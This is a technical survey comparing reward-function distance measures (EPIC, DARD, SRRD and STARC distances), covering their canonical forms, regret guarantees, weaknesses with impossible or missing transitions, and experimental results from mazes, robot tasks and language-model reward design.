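"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" measured EPIC distances using transitions from three policies in the training maze: a random policy, an expert, and a mixture that switches between them. Separately, new policies were trained on each reward, with nine runs per maze, and scored with the true reward. The test maze has its wall in a different position, so a policy trained in the first maze runs into it.

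| Reward | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | True return, training maze | True return, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
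| Mirage | 0.017 | <0.001 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Each learned reward either worked in both the training maze and the test maze or failed in both. The regression and preference rewards worked, and their EPIC distances from the true reward were at most 0.1. Both AIRL rewards failed, and their distances were 0.4 or more.

The two policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards did work in the training maze. They scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as a policy trained on the true reward. Judged by these policies, the rewards would have seemed good, but new policies trained on the finished rewards did very badly in the same maze. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions that AIRL's own policies took, but not on those that a new policy tries as it learns. EPIC correctly predicted that the rewards would train bad policies, but retraining in the original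 maze would have shown this too. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that EPIC can predict failures that appear only in a new environment.

EPIC separated the good rewards from the bad ones but was less reliable at ranking the good ones. The regression reward was closer to the true reward than the preference reward was, but the preference reward produced better policies in the test maze. Those policies even did better than policies trained on the true reward, which shows that returns also depend on how easily an algorithm can learn from a reward. The regression and preference rewards also had the advantage of being trained on transitions from a coverage distribution, the kind of data on which EPIC then compared them. Gleave and colleagues also tracked rewards during training and found that EPIC distance and regret rose and fell together.

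### When the coverage distribution misleads

Using a different policy to supply the transitions changed the EPIC distance of each learned reward by less than a factor of two and left the ranking of the rewards the same. Gleave and colleagues call EPIC robust on this basis.

Mirage shows the limit of that robustness. Under expert coverage, its distance from the true reward was 0.00005, the same as the estimate for the true reward against itself, although training on Mirage gave one of the worst returns in the table. The expert almost never goes near the spot where Mirage differs from the true reward, and the random policy rarely gets that far. The mixture follows the expert round the wall and then wanders, so it reaches the spot, and the distance rises to 0.40. Nobody knows in advance where a learned reward is wrong, so a low distance under narrow coverage is weak evidence that the reward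 is correct.

Gleave and colleagues also tried four deliberately bad coverage distributions. Two drew states and next states independently, so the point mass could jump across the maze. The third came from a random policy confined to a tiny square away from the goal, and the fourth from a policy that heads for the corner opposite the goal. They write that EPIC's ranking of the learned rewards changed under only one of the four, while the ranking by NPEC, a rival distance, changed under two. But their table of distances shows two changes for EPIC as well.

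With the tiny square, the change was serious because the regression reward, which trains near-expert policies, got a distance of 0.71, as if it were unrelated to the true reward. With the policy that heads for the wrong corner, only the two AIRL rewards swapped places in the ranking, which matters less because both are bad. Mirage looked nearly identical to the true reward under all four distributions, with a distance of at most 0.04.

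### What later users found

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021) used EPIC to compare IRL methods from machine learning and economics. They also measured the directed regret, which they call the expected value difference. In all their environments, EPIC distances fell as the methods received more demonstrations, as we would expect from a sensible measure.

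In Objectworld, a grid scattered with coloured objects, a method called CCP had a much lower EPIC distance than the other methods but similar regret. Sanghvi and colleagues call this a limitation of EPIC, because it can distinguish between rewards whose optimal policies are similar.

The observation is consistent with the theorem, which doesn't say that a larger distance means more regret. The extra distance is misleading if the reward will be used only in that grid, but if it will be used elsewhere, the distance may reflect a real difference, as it does for Path and Cliff. Sanghvi and colleagues' comparison doesn't test the learned rewards under other transition probabilities, so it can't show whether the distance reflects such a difference.

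A study of robot skills, *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (Adeniji, Xie and Abbeel, 2022), gives a more favourable result. The researchers started with a simulated robot that had already learned a range of skills, each with its own reward function. For a new task, they chose the skill whose reward had the lowest EPIC distance from the task's reward, without running the robot. In a task of pushing a block to a goal, their best version of this method scored 80 before any further training. Choosing skills by trying them out scored between 72 and 75, and choosing at random scored 52. In one test, replacing EPIC with plain differences between the rewards cut the score from 21 to below 9.

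Adeniji and colleagues also found a strong negative correlation between EPIC distance and task reward on a flat surface, where the skills with the largest distances moved directly away from the goal. These conditions suit EPIC well. The candidate rewards ranged from nearly right to nearly opposite, and the transitions came from all over the workspace. Each skill also already had a trained policy, so it mattered less how easily an agent could learn from each reward.

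*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026, tested EPIC in harder conditions, using four systems in which a language model writes a reward function, trains a policy on it and revises the reward after seeing the result. The researchers measured the EPIC distance from the best reward of each round to the benchmark's hand-written reference reward. They used ten robot-arm tasks from Meta-World and four movement tasks from MuJoCo, with ten runs of five rounds for each system.

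The distances were about 0.2 to 0.3 on Meta-World, compared with 0.65 for random rewards, and 0.3 to 0.45 on MuJoCo, compared with 0.74. Revising the rewards did not generally reduce the distance. On Meta-World, it fell significantly in only 1 of 40 combinations of system and task, and rose in 10. Distance was barely correlated with benchmark score overall, with a rank correlation of −0.08 on Meta-World and +0.08 on MuJoCo, although the correlation reached ±0.4 on some individual tasks.

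However, these correlations don't test EPIC's theorem, which limits the loss of reference reward, because the benchmark scores don't measure return under the reference reward. On Meta-World, the score is the share of test episodes in which the robot completes the task at least once. A robot that opens a drawer at the last moment scores as well as one that opens it immediately, although it may collect much less of the reference reward. On MuJoCo, the score is a physical quantity such as the distance travelled, while the reference reward for running also subtracts a penalty for effort.

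Other features of the study also make a correlation hard to find. The published systems were already close to the maximum score on six of the ten Meta-World tasks, which leaves little variation to predict. The researchers chose a modest learning algorithm because a stronger one solves several of these tasks under almost any reasonable reward. Each policy trained for a million steps, so its score also depended on how quickly the algorithm could learn from the reward. Shaping can greatly change that speed, and EPIC ignores shaping by design. The coverage data also came from a competent policy, and data of that kind hid the fault in Mirage.

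The result therefore suggests that many rewards at some distance from the reference can train successful policies, more than it suggests that EPIC measures distance badly. It does count against using EPIC to pick the best of several decent rewards, at least when the coverage distribution comes from a competent policy. It also suggests that no single cut-off separates good rewards from bad ones. In the maze, two rewards at a distance of 0.40 produced very poor policies, while the best rewards that the systems found on MuJoCo were typically at distances of 0.3 to 0.45.

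## Comparing rewards only on transitions that can happen

EPIC's canonical form uses the average reward for leaving each state, taken over randomly drawn next states, whether or not the agent could reach them. A hand-written reward function has a definite value for every such transition, but a learned one is usually a neural network trained only on transitions that occurred, so its output for the others is arbitrary. Two later distances, DARD and SRRD, try to remove shaping while relying less on these values.

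### What goes wrong with impossible transitions

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. No training data contains such a jump, so a learned reward for it could be almost anything. Yet EPIC averages mostly over jumps like this. For example, if a robot moves one step left or right at a time in a corridor with 100 positions, and EPIC draws next states uniformly, the robot can't reach 98 of the 100 in one step.

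Recorded data doesn't solve the problem, because EPIC still pairs each state with states from elsewhere in the data.

To show the effect, Wulfe and colleagues built a reward that equals a shaped version of the true reward on every feasible transition and returns random noise on the rest. Agents trained on it did at least as well as agents trained on the true reward. The EPIC distance between the two rewards was 0.64 in one simulation and 0.53 in another, compared with about 0.71 for unrelated rewards.

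EPIC nonetheless worked on the learned rewards in Gleave and colleagues' maze. Wulfe and colleagues point out that the true reward there does not depend on the next state. The outputs of networks trained on it tend not to depend on the next state either, so an impossible next state has little effect on them.

### How DARD uses a transition model

Wulfe and colleagues' alternative is DARD, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance. It needs a transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. The model can be a simulator or a network trained on recorded transitions. The canonical form is

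C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') − E[R(s, A, S')] + γE[R(s', A, S'')] − γE[R(S', A, S'')].

A is a random action, S' is a state that the model predicts after s, and S'' is a state that it predicts after s'. The formula has the same form as EPIC's, but its next states come from the model. As in EPIC, DARD then takes the Pearson distance between the two canonical rewards under a coverage distribution.

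Shaping still cancels. The first two averages remove the potentials of s and s', as in EPIC, but add −γE[Φ(S')] and γ²E[Φ(S'')], which the last average removes. Two rewards that differ only by scaling and shaping therefore have a DARD distance of 0, even if the model is inaccurate.

The last average also reintroduces some impossible transitions. Suppose the robot in the corridor moves from position 5 to position 6. Then S' is 4 or 6, and S'' is 5 or 7, so the average includes a jump from 4 to 7. That jump is impossible, but it is much closer to a real move than a jump from 4 to 90, which EPIC would include. Wulfe and colleagues expected learned rewards to be fairly accurate on impossible transitions that are this close to real ones.

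### How well DARD predicted returns

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in two simulations. In Bouncing Balls, an agent travels to a goal while avoiding other moving balls. In Reacher, a robot arm moves its tip to a target. They learned three rewards in each simulation by fitting networks to a shaped version of the true reward or to preferences that they generated from true returns:

- "regression" learned from labelled transitions that occurred;
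- "shuffled regression" learned from labelled transitions with randomly paired next states, which is the kind of data EPIC uses for its averages;
- "preferences" learned from comparisons between stretches of behaviour.

They then trained a policy on each reward and scored the policy with the true reward. The table gives each reward's distance from the true reward under coverage from random actions, averaged over five runs of the whole procedure.

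| Reward | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: true return | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| True reward, shaped | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Noise on impossible transitions | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Shuffled regression | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
| Regression | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
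| Preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

The two regression rewards in Bouncing Balls train equally good policies, but EPIC gives one a distance of 0.014 and the other 0.690. The main difference between them is whether the network was trained on impossible transitions, so the gap is good evidence that EPIC's error comes from those transitions. Shuffled training, which includes them, is not much of a remedy outside simulations, because a person would have to assign rewards to impossible events such as a robot teleporting.

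In Reacher, EPIC puts the preference reward slightly closer to the true reward than the regression reward is, although policies trained on the preference reward earn less than half as much. The gap in distance is only about one and a half standard errors, so EPIC failed to distinguish the two rewards more than it ranked them wrongly. DARD ranks them correctly by a margin well beyond the noise, and also does so under expert coverage.

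But the size of a DARD distance is hard to interpret. In Reacher, return collapses as the distance rises from 0.050 to 0.064, while in Bouncing Balls a reward with a distance of 0.110 still works. Under expert coverage in Reacher, even the good regression reward has a distance of 0.184. A user can therefore compare DARD distances within one environment and coverage distribution, but can't apply the same cut-off to others.

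The conditions also favoured DARD. In Bouncing Balls, Wulfe and colleagues deliberately gave the networks input features that become unreliable on impossible transitions, such as the squared distance a ball has moved. In Reacher, they added a bonus for reaching the goal and lengthened the time between states, so that neighbouring transitions would have clearly different rewards. In a further test of 128 randomly weighted rewards in Reacher, small DARD distances generally went with high returns. Some exceptions came from rewards so sparse that the agent needed more training to learn from them, a difficulty that no reward distance is meant to detect.

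### Small steps and faulty models

The extra time between states in Reacher matters because DARD does badly when neighbouring transitions have nearly the same reward. Wulfe and colleagues learned a reward by regression in the original PointMaze, the maze from Gleave and colleagues' experiments. Under random coverage, the learned reward's distance from the true reward was 0.015 with EPIC and 0.195 with DARD. Under expert coverage, the distances were 0.034 and 0.480.

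DARD goes wrong here because it compares each transition with its neighbours. If the reward varies by 1 across a maze but by only 0.01 from one step to the next, random errors of about 0.01 in the learned reward are negligible compared with the variation across the maze. But once DARD has subtracted the local averages, the errors are as large as what remains of the reward. When Wulfe and colleagues made each time step five times longer, the DARD distance under random coverage fell from 0.195 to 0.016.

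An inaccurate transition model can also distort the distance. Wulfe and colleagues repeated their main experiments with learned models, and most of the distances barely changed, partly because DARD predicts only one step ahead, so errors don't build up. The exception was Reacher with expert coverage, where the distance for the regression reward fell from 0.184 to 0.143. The learned model tended to predict that the tip of the arm would end up farther from the goal than it did, so fewer of its predictions fell near the edge of the goal area, where the two rewards disagreed most.

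A transition model that fails to predict some possible transitions can make rewards look more alike than they are. In driving, a model trained on ordinary traffic might never predict a crash. DARD could then treat two rewards as equivalent even though they score crashes differently, unless the recorded transitions include crashes.

### Objections to DARD's canonical form

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the STARC distances, raises several objections to DARD, mostly about the last average. This average depends on s and s' jointly, whereas a shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) depends on each separately. DARD's canonical reward is therefore not necessarily a shaped version of the original. EPIC's always is, and the proof of EPIC's regret bound uses this fact. DARD has no proven regret bound, and Skalse and colleagues say it is unclear whether a reward and its DARD canonical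 form rank policies in the same order.

Rewards for impossible transitions can affect DARD's canonical reward, as the three-door hall shows. The true reward is 3, 2 and 0 for entering rooms A, B and C. Suppose a learned reward is correct on every transition that can happen but gives −50 for going directly from A to C, which the robot can't do. When DARD canonicalises the move from the hall into C, S' is A, B or C with equal probability and S'' is always C, so the impossible move has a weight of one third in the average reward for going from S' to S''. DARD subtracts γ times this average, so with γ = 0.9 the −50 adds 0.9 × 50/3 = 15 to the canonical reward for entering C. An agent trained on the canonical reward would go to C, the worst room.

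The DARD distance is equally misleading. The true and learned rewards give every policy the same return, but the distance between them is 0.98, almost the maximum, if the coverage distribution contains only the three moves from the hall into a room.

Skalse and colleagues use a different example to prove that DARD can be positive when there is no regret. Three states follow one another in a fixed cycle, whatever the agent does, and two rewards differ only on transitions outside the cycle. They sample states and next states independently, so the sample includes impossible transitions. Wulfe and colleagues instead sample from policies running in the environment. With such a sample, both canonical rewards are zero throughout the cycle, so the distance is undefined rather than positive. The example doesn't apply to DARD as Wulfe and colleagues use it, but in the hall example DARD has the same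 fault even when the sample contains only possible transitions.

How much the fault matters depends on the environment. In the hall, one action can lead to three places with no route between them, so the last average mixes unrelated states. In Reacher, states within one step of each other are similar. The regression reward's distance there is 0.050, against 0.031 with shuffled training, which suggests only modest damage. DARD thus works best when steps are short enough for the mixed-up transitions to be plausible, but long enough for neighbouring rewards to differ.

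Two other objections matter less in practice. Canonicalising twice can give a different result from canonicalising once, but nobody needs to do it twice. The canonical reward may not average zero, which complicates a proof but doesn't affect a correlation. A more serious omission is that DARD, like EPIC, is designed to remove shaping but not S'-redistribution, even though it has the transition model needed to remove S'-redistribution.

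Skalse and colleagues also measured the correlation between distance and regret in small, randomly generated environments, using 49,152 pairs of random rewards. It was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD, so knowing the dynamics gave DARD almost no advantage. These rewards were not learned, so their values on impossible transitions were as reliable as the rest. This suggests that DARD's advantage in Wulfe and colleagues' experiments came from avoiding unreliable values.

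### SRRD and missing rewards

DARD assumes that someone can query the reward function on any transition the model predicts. Nyanhongo and colleagues consider a harder case, in which the reward is known only from a list of recorded transitions and their values. Most of the values that canonicalisation needs are then missing. A ten-by-ten grid with four actions has 40,000 combinations of state, action and next state, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can produce fewer than 400 of them.

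When transitions are missing, the usual estimate of EPIC sums the available rewards but divides by the number there would be with complete data, so its averages are too small and remove only part of the shaping. Nyanhongo and colleagues demonstrated this with eight states, a reward of 1 everywhere and random shaping. The canonical reward for a given transition should be the same whatever the shaping. Over 1,000 trials, its standard deviation was 0 with complete data, 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing, and 7.36 with about 77% missing.

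Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) has four more terms in its canonical form than EPIC or DARD:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)].

The symbols stand for groups of states in the data:

- S₁ contains the states that follow s', and S₅ those that follow S₁.
- S₂ contains the non-terminal states that follow s, and S₆ those that follow S₂.
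- S₃ contains every state from which a recorded transition starts, and S₄ the states that follow S₃.

The first three averages combine DARD's use of the observed successors of s and s' with EPIC's use of an overall average. They cancel the potentials of s and s' but leave those of S₁, S₂, S₃ and S₄. Each of the other four terms cancels one of these four potentials and introduces the potential of a later state. S₅ and S₆ each appear twice with opposite signs, so their potentials cancel too.

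Only the last two terms deliberately pair states with the successors of other states, and some data should exist even for these terms. S₁ is part of S₄, so the recorded transitions from S₁ to S₅ also count towards the average from S₄ to S₅. The same holds for S₂ and S₃.

The extra terms take more computation. With 100 transitions to canonicalise and 100 state-action pairs for the averages, SRRD and DARD need on the order of a million reward values, while EPIC needs about 10,000.

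### What the robustness theorem proves

Nyanhongo and colleagues prove an upper limit on what they call the relative shaping error. This is the shaping left over after canonicalisation, divided by the largest value the unshaped canonical reward could take. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, the limit is M/Z for EPIC, 2M/3Z for DARD and M/3Z for SRRD.

SRRD's lower limit is weaker evidence than it looks. The proof uses the same allowance for leftover shaping, 2M, for every method and divides it by Z times the number of terms that remain when the doubtful transitions are missing: two for EPIC, three for DARD and six for SRRD. A formula with more of these terms would get a lower limit even if it removed no more shaping. Nyanhongo and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem may not predict how the methods rank in practice.

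An earlier line of the proof supports SRRD more strongly. Before the proof rounds up to 2M, the leftover shaping in this worst case is at most (1 + γ)M for EPIC, γ(1 + γ)M for DARD and γ²(1 + γ)M for SRRD. With γ = 0.7, the value in the main experiments, these limits are 1.70M, 1.19M and 0.83M. With γ = 0.99 they are 1.99M, 1.97M and 1.95M, so SRRD's advantage nearly disappears for an agent that gives distant rewards a lot of weight.

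The theorem also assumes that almost no data is missing from the terms that pair states with their own successors. But the sample formula pairs every state in S₁ with every state in S₅. For a robot at position 6 in the corridor, S₁ contains 5 and 7, and S₅ contains 4, 6 and 8. Two of the six pairs, 5 to 8 and 7 to 4, are impossible transitions, so this term is missing a third of its data.

SRRD has a regret bound of the same form as EPIC's, with a constant of 32 instead of 16 because its canonical form has eight terms rather than four. The bound applies to SRRD computed from the full reward function, not to estimates from sparse data. One step of the proof treats all the groups of next states as identical. They are identical if every state can follow every other, but in that case SRRD, DARD and EPIC have the same canonical form and SRRD is unnecessary.

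### SRRD against EPIC and DARD

In their first experiment, Nyanhongo and colleagues used a 20-by-20 grid and a grid version of Bouncing Balls. They took samples from a reward and from a shaped copy of it, so the correct distance was 0, and varied the number of recorded runs from 1 to 2,000. SRRD approached 0 with the least data, followed by DARD and then EPIC. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, fewer than 10% of all transitions appeared in the data, and EPIC did little better than a Pearson distance with no canonicalisation.

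These results show that SRRD recognises equivalent rewards more often, but a distance that was always 0 would get a perfect score on that test. The second experiment therefore tests whether SRRD can also tell different rewards apart, by identifying agents from their rewards. Nyanhongo and colleagues collected behaviour from several agents, obtained rewards for each batch by hand or by one of three IRL methods, and gave each new reward the most common label among its nearest neighbours. They did this in seven settings, including the video game StarCraft II, robot manipulation and hospital records.

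SRRD had the highest accuracy in 23 of the 28 combinations of setting and reward type. On average it was a little under four percentage points more accurate than EPIC or DARD and about six points more accurate than the plain Pearson distance. The largest gain over EPIC was in a drone battle, where SRRD identified 78.3% of agents and EPIC 63.7%. With some IRL rewards the differences were under one point. Neither experiment trained policies on the rewards, so there is no evidence yet that SRRD predicts regret better than the older distances.

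SRRD did poorly in a smaller test, in which Nyanhongo and colleagues learned a reward by IRL in a 15-by-15 grid and compared two shaped samples of it. The correct distance was again 0, but SRRD gave 0.56 to 0.64, depending on the policy that collected the data, and about 0.58 even with every feasible transition included. EPIC and DARD did worse, at 0.63 to 0.70. All three gave distances close to those expected for unrelated rewards.

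Part of the problem is how the estimates treat missing values. In another test, dividing by the number of rewards recorded generally improved all three methods when data was sparse. Filling in the missing values by regression also helped when the reward was a simple function of the state and action, but not when it was irregular.

### One environment or many

EPIC's regret bound applies to any transition probabilities, provided coverage is broad enough. DARD and SRRD take their next states from a model or from data, so their distances describe one environment. Before either method existed, Gleave and colleagues defended EPIC's use of impossible transitions by arguing that a transition that is impossible in training may become possible in deployment if the starting states or transition probabilities differ.

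Wulfe and colleagues accept that if nothing is known about the dynamics, two rewards that disagree only on impossible transitions could justifiably count as different. They recommend DARD where the dynamics are unlikely to change much, as in many physical settings. For example, they suggest that a company could use it to compare a reward retrained on new data with the version already in service. If the two are far apart, engineers can inspect the differences before releasing the new one.

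What DARD misses depends on how the environment changes. Locking door A in the hall removes a transition and adds none. With data on all three doors, and rewards of 0 for impossible moves, the DARD distance between (3, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 2) is 0.65, so DARD detects the fault before anyone locks the door. Opening a passage from A to C adds a move that was not in any training data. If the learned reward for that move is far too high, a comparison restricted to the old transitions will not detect the error.

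EPIC would count that error, but also errors on jumps that no change to the building could make possible, so a large EPIC distance from a learned reward may reflect only noise. A small EPIC distance is more informative, because it means that the two rewards agree even with impossible transitions included in the averages.

If the future environment is known, a user can take the transition probabilities from it instead of from the training environment, as Skalse and colleagues recommend for their own distances. A user could do the same with DARD by changing its transition model and its sample of transitions. Some of the learned reward's values would again be arbitrary, because the network was not trained on the new transitions. This time the comparison should include them, since an agent trained in that environment would learn from the same values.

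## STARC distances and their two-sided guarantee

Scaling, shaping and S'-redistribution all leave the order of policies unchanged in a known environment, but EPIC and DARD ignore only the first two. *A general framework for reward function distances*, a 2022 workshop paper, criticised both distances as ad hoc and defined a more general class that includes EPIC as a special case. A year later, Skalse and colleagues introduced the STARC (STAndardised Reward Comparison) distances, which ignore all three changes. Within one environment, a STARC distance gives upper and lower bounds on a form of regret.

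### What sound and complete mean

Skalse and colleagues call a distance d sound if there is a positive constant U with the following property. Take any two rewards R₁ and R₂, and write J₁ and J₂ for the average returns under them. For any two policies π₁ and π₂ with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

Suppose R₁ is the true reward and R₂ the learned one, and an agent switches from π₁ to π₂ because π₂ does at least as well under R₂. The left side is the true return the agent loses by switching. The bracket on the right is the range of J₁, from the worst policy to the best, so the bound limits the loss as a fraction of that range.

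A distance is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

The distance must also be 0 if all policies tie under both rewards. A small value rules out a large loss if the distance is sound, and a large value means that some switch would cause a large loss if the distance is complete. U and L can depend on the environment but not on the rewards.

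These definitions cover all pairs of policies, which makes them stricter than directed regret. In the hall with three doors, a true reward of (3, 2, 0) and a learned reward of (3, 0, 2) give a directed regret of 0 while door A is open. But a policy that takes door A two times in three and door B otherwise has a learned return of 2, the same as always taking door C. Switching from that policy to door C lowers the true return by 2.67, or 89% of the range, which is the largest such loss for any pair of policies in the hall.

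The stricter definition is useful because training often stops before it reaches an optimal policy, and an agent that is still improving may make a bad switch. But under this definition, completeness gives no lower bound on directed regret. A complete distance must separate (3, 2, 0) from (3, 0, 2), even though an agent that fully optimises the second reward loses nothing while door A is open. In a 2025 summary, Joar Skalse writes that a STARC distance is small exactly when optimising either reward leads to similar outcomes. That is true only if "optimising" includes partial improvement. In the original paper, Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their notion of regret is fairly strong, and that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances.

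Skalse and Abate show that a sound and complete pseudometric assigns two rewards a distance of zero exactly when they rank all policies the same way. It must therefore be invariant to S'-redistribution as well as scaling and shaping.

### Why EPIC is neither

EPIC includes rewards for transitions that can't happen, and these can outweigh the rest. Suppose the true reward is (3, 2, 0) and the learned reward is its negative, (−3, −2, 0), which sends the robot to the worst room. The EPIC distance between them is 1, as it should be. Now add 100 to both rewards for jumping straight from room A to room C, which the robot can't do. No policy's return changes, but with uniform coverage the EPIC distance drops to 0.03, because the shared 100 dominates both canonical rewards.

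Increasing the number would bring the distance as close to 0 as we like, but the possible loss would stay at 100% of the range. EPIC is therefore not sound in the hall, and Skalse and colleagues prove that it is not sound in any environment.

This doesn't contradict EPIC's own regret theorem, which measures the loss against the size of the true reward, ‖R‖. The impossible jump raises ‖R‖ from 0.90 to 25 but leaves the range of returns at 3. Skalse and colleagues argue that it is better to measure the loss against the range, because losing almost all the available return is serious however large the numbers in the reward function are. They also extend EPIC's theorem from optimal policies to all pairs of policies, with one constant for all transition probabilities. EPIC therefore has a guarantee that holds across environments, which STARC distances lack, but it is weaker.

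The impossible jump can also make equivalent rewards look like opposites. If one copy of the true reward gives 100 for the jump and another gives −100, their EPIC distance is 0.9995, although they give every policy the same return. More generally, Skalse and Abate (2024) state in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that, starting from any reward, S'-redistribution alone can produce two rewards whose EPIC distance is arbitrarily close to 1. Optimizing one reward in such a pair instead of the other loses no return, so EPIC is not complete either.

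The jump might become possible in another building, where the two copies would really differ. But EPIC can also separate rewards that agree in every environment. In an example adapted from Skalse and colleagues, one reward is 1 if the action for door A takes the robot from the hall to A, 0.1 if the same action takes it to B, and 0 for everything else. A second reward swaps the 1 and the 0.1. Whatever the transition probabilities are, the robot's only goal under either reward is to choose that action in the hall as often as it can. The two rewards therefore order all policies identically, yet the EPIC distance between them is 0.66, close to the 0.71 between unrelated rewards.

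### Building a STARC distance

A STARC distance canonicalises both rewards, normalises them, and measures the difference between the results. The canonicalisation c must be linear, and it may change a reward only by shaping and S'-redistribution. Two rewards must have the same canonical form exactly when they differ only by those two transformations.

Skalse and colleagues give two ways to do this. The practical one, Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL), uses a fixed policy π:

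c(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') − V^π(s) + γV^π(S')].

Here S' is a next state drawn from the environment's transition probabilities for s and a, and V^π(s) is the average return from s if the agent follows π. The result is how much better it is to take action a once and then follow π than to follow π from the start.

Suppose π chooses a door at random in the hall. Under the true reward, the hall has a value of 1.67 and each room a value of 0. The canonical rewards are therefore 1.33 for door A, 0.33 for door B and −1.67 for door C. Adding shaping with a potential of 10 in room C gives the robot 9 for entering C and −1 for every later step there. Room C now has a value of −10, and the canonical reward for door C is 9 − 1.67 + 0.9 × (−10) = −1.67, as before.

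Averaging over S' removes S'-redistribution. The average includes only next states that can occur, so the impossible jump from A to C doesn't affect the canonical reward.

Finding V^π is policy evaluation, so it doesn't require searching for a good policy. The policy π can be uniformly random, as long as it is the same for every reward. In a large environment, a neural network can learn V^π from sampled transitions, so the user doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. This is still more work than EPIC requires, because each reward needs its own value network.

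Skalse and colleagues say that V^π could be computed in a different environment, chosen to make the calculation easy. Their proof covers this for shaping but not for S'-redistribution, which can change V^π if the other environment has different transition probabilities. The shortcut works if the user first replaces each reward with its average under the original transition probabilities.

The other canonicalisation maps R to the reward with the smallest L2 norm (its L2 distance from zero) among all those that shaping and S'-redistribution can produce from R. There is always exactly one such reward. This minimal-norm version is convenient for proofs and gives tighter regret bounds, but Skalse and colleagues found that it required too much computation in their experiments.

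The second step removes scale by dividing each canonical reward by its norm, unless the reward is zero everywhere, in which case it stays unchanged. STARC distances are therefore defined for the all-zero reward, unlike EPIC. The norm can be the L2 norm or many others, including the range of returns, max J − min J. Normalising by the range gives every nonzero canonical reward a range of exactly 1, but finding the range requires optimisation.

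The last step measures the distance between the two normalised rewards, using any norm or any metric that stays within constant factors of a norm. With the L2 norm, the result runs from 0 to 2. Skalse and Abate halve it to put it on the same scale as EPIC.

The table compares EPIC with the halved, value-based STARC distance in the hall. "The jump" is the impossible move from A to C, and the worst loss is the largest share of the true range that an agent can lose by switching policies.

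| Rewards compared | Worst loss | EPIC | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 0) and (6, 4, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 2) | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| (3, 2, 0) and (−3, −2, 0), both with 100 for the jump | 1 | 0.03 | 1 |
| (3, 2, 0) with 100 for the jump, and with −100 | 0 | 0.9995 | 0 |

The minimal-norm version gives the same STARC distances here. In other environments, the two versions can differ.

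### Rewards as directions

There is a geometric way to see why this construction works. For each transition, count how often a policy makes it on average, with later steps discounted. The list of these counts is the policy's occupancy measure, η^π. Multiplying each count by the reward for that transition and adding up the results gives the return:

J(π) = η^π · R.

Each policy is thus a point, and together the policies fill a many-sided solid called a polytope. A reward is an arrow, and a policy's return rises as its point moves in the arrow's direction. In the hall example, each way of choosing a door is a point in a triangle with corners A, B and C. Projected onto the triangle's plane, the arrows for the rewards (3, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 2) are 82 degrees apart.

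Shaping and S'-redistribution move the arrow only in directions that do not affect how policies compare. Canonicalisation removes those directions, which in the hall reduces a reward from 48 dimensions to 8. Normalisation then removes the arrow's length, leaving only its direction. Skalse and colleagues explain that every STARC distance is equivalent, up to constant factors, to the angle between the two arrows as they appear within the polytope.

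The proof of completeness uses a small ball inside the polytope and two policies on opposite sides of it that have the same return under R₂. Switching between these policies leaves J₂ unchanged but changes J₁ by an amount that grows with the angle between the arrows. If the angle is large, switching in one of the two directions therefore lowers J₁ substantially.

The proof of soundness is much like the proof of EPIC's regret theorem until the last step, which multiplies the loss by the size of the canonical reward to convert it back to the original units. With STARC, this size is at most a constant times the range of returns. With EPIC, the reward for an impossible jump can make the canonical reward huge while the range stays small, so this step fails.

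Skalse and colleagues also prove that any two sound and complete pseudometrics are equivalent up to constant factors. For two such distances d and d', the worst loss as a share of the range is at least L·d and at most U'·d', where L is the lower-bound constant for d and U' is the upper-bound constant for d'. Therefore d ≤ (U'/L)·d', and the same argument holds with d and d' swapped. They conclude that nobody should expect to improve substantially on STARC distances.

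That conclusion is stronger in theory than in practice, because the proofs show that the constants exist without showing that they are small, and two STARC distances can still rank the same learned rewards differently. The result also covers only pseudometrics, which are symmetric by definition, so it can't show that a symmetric distance is better than an asymmetric one.

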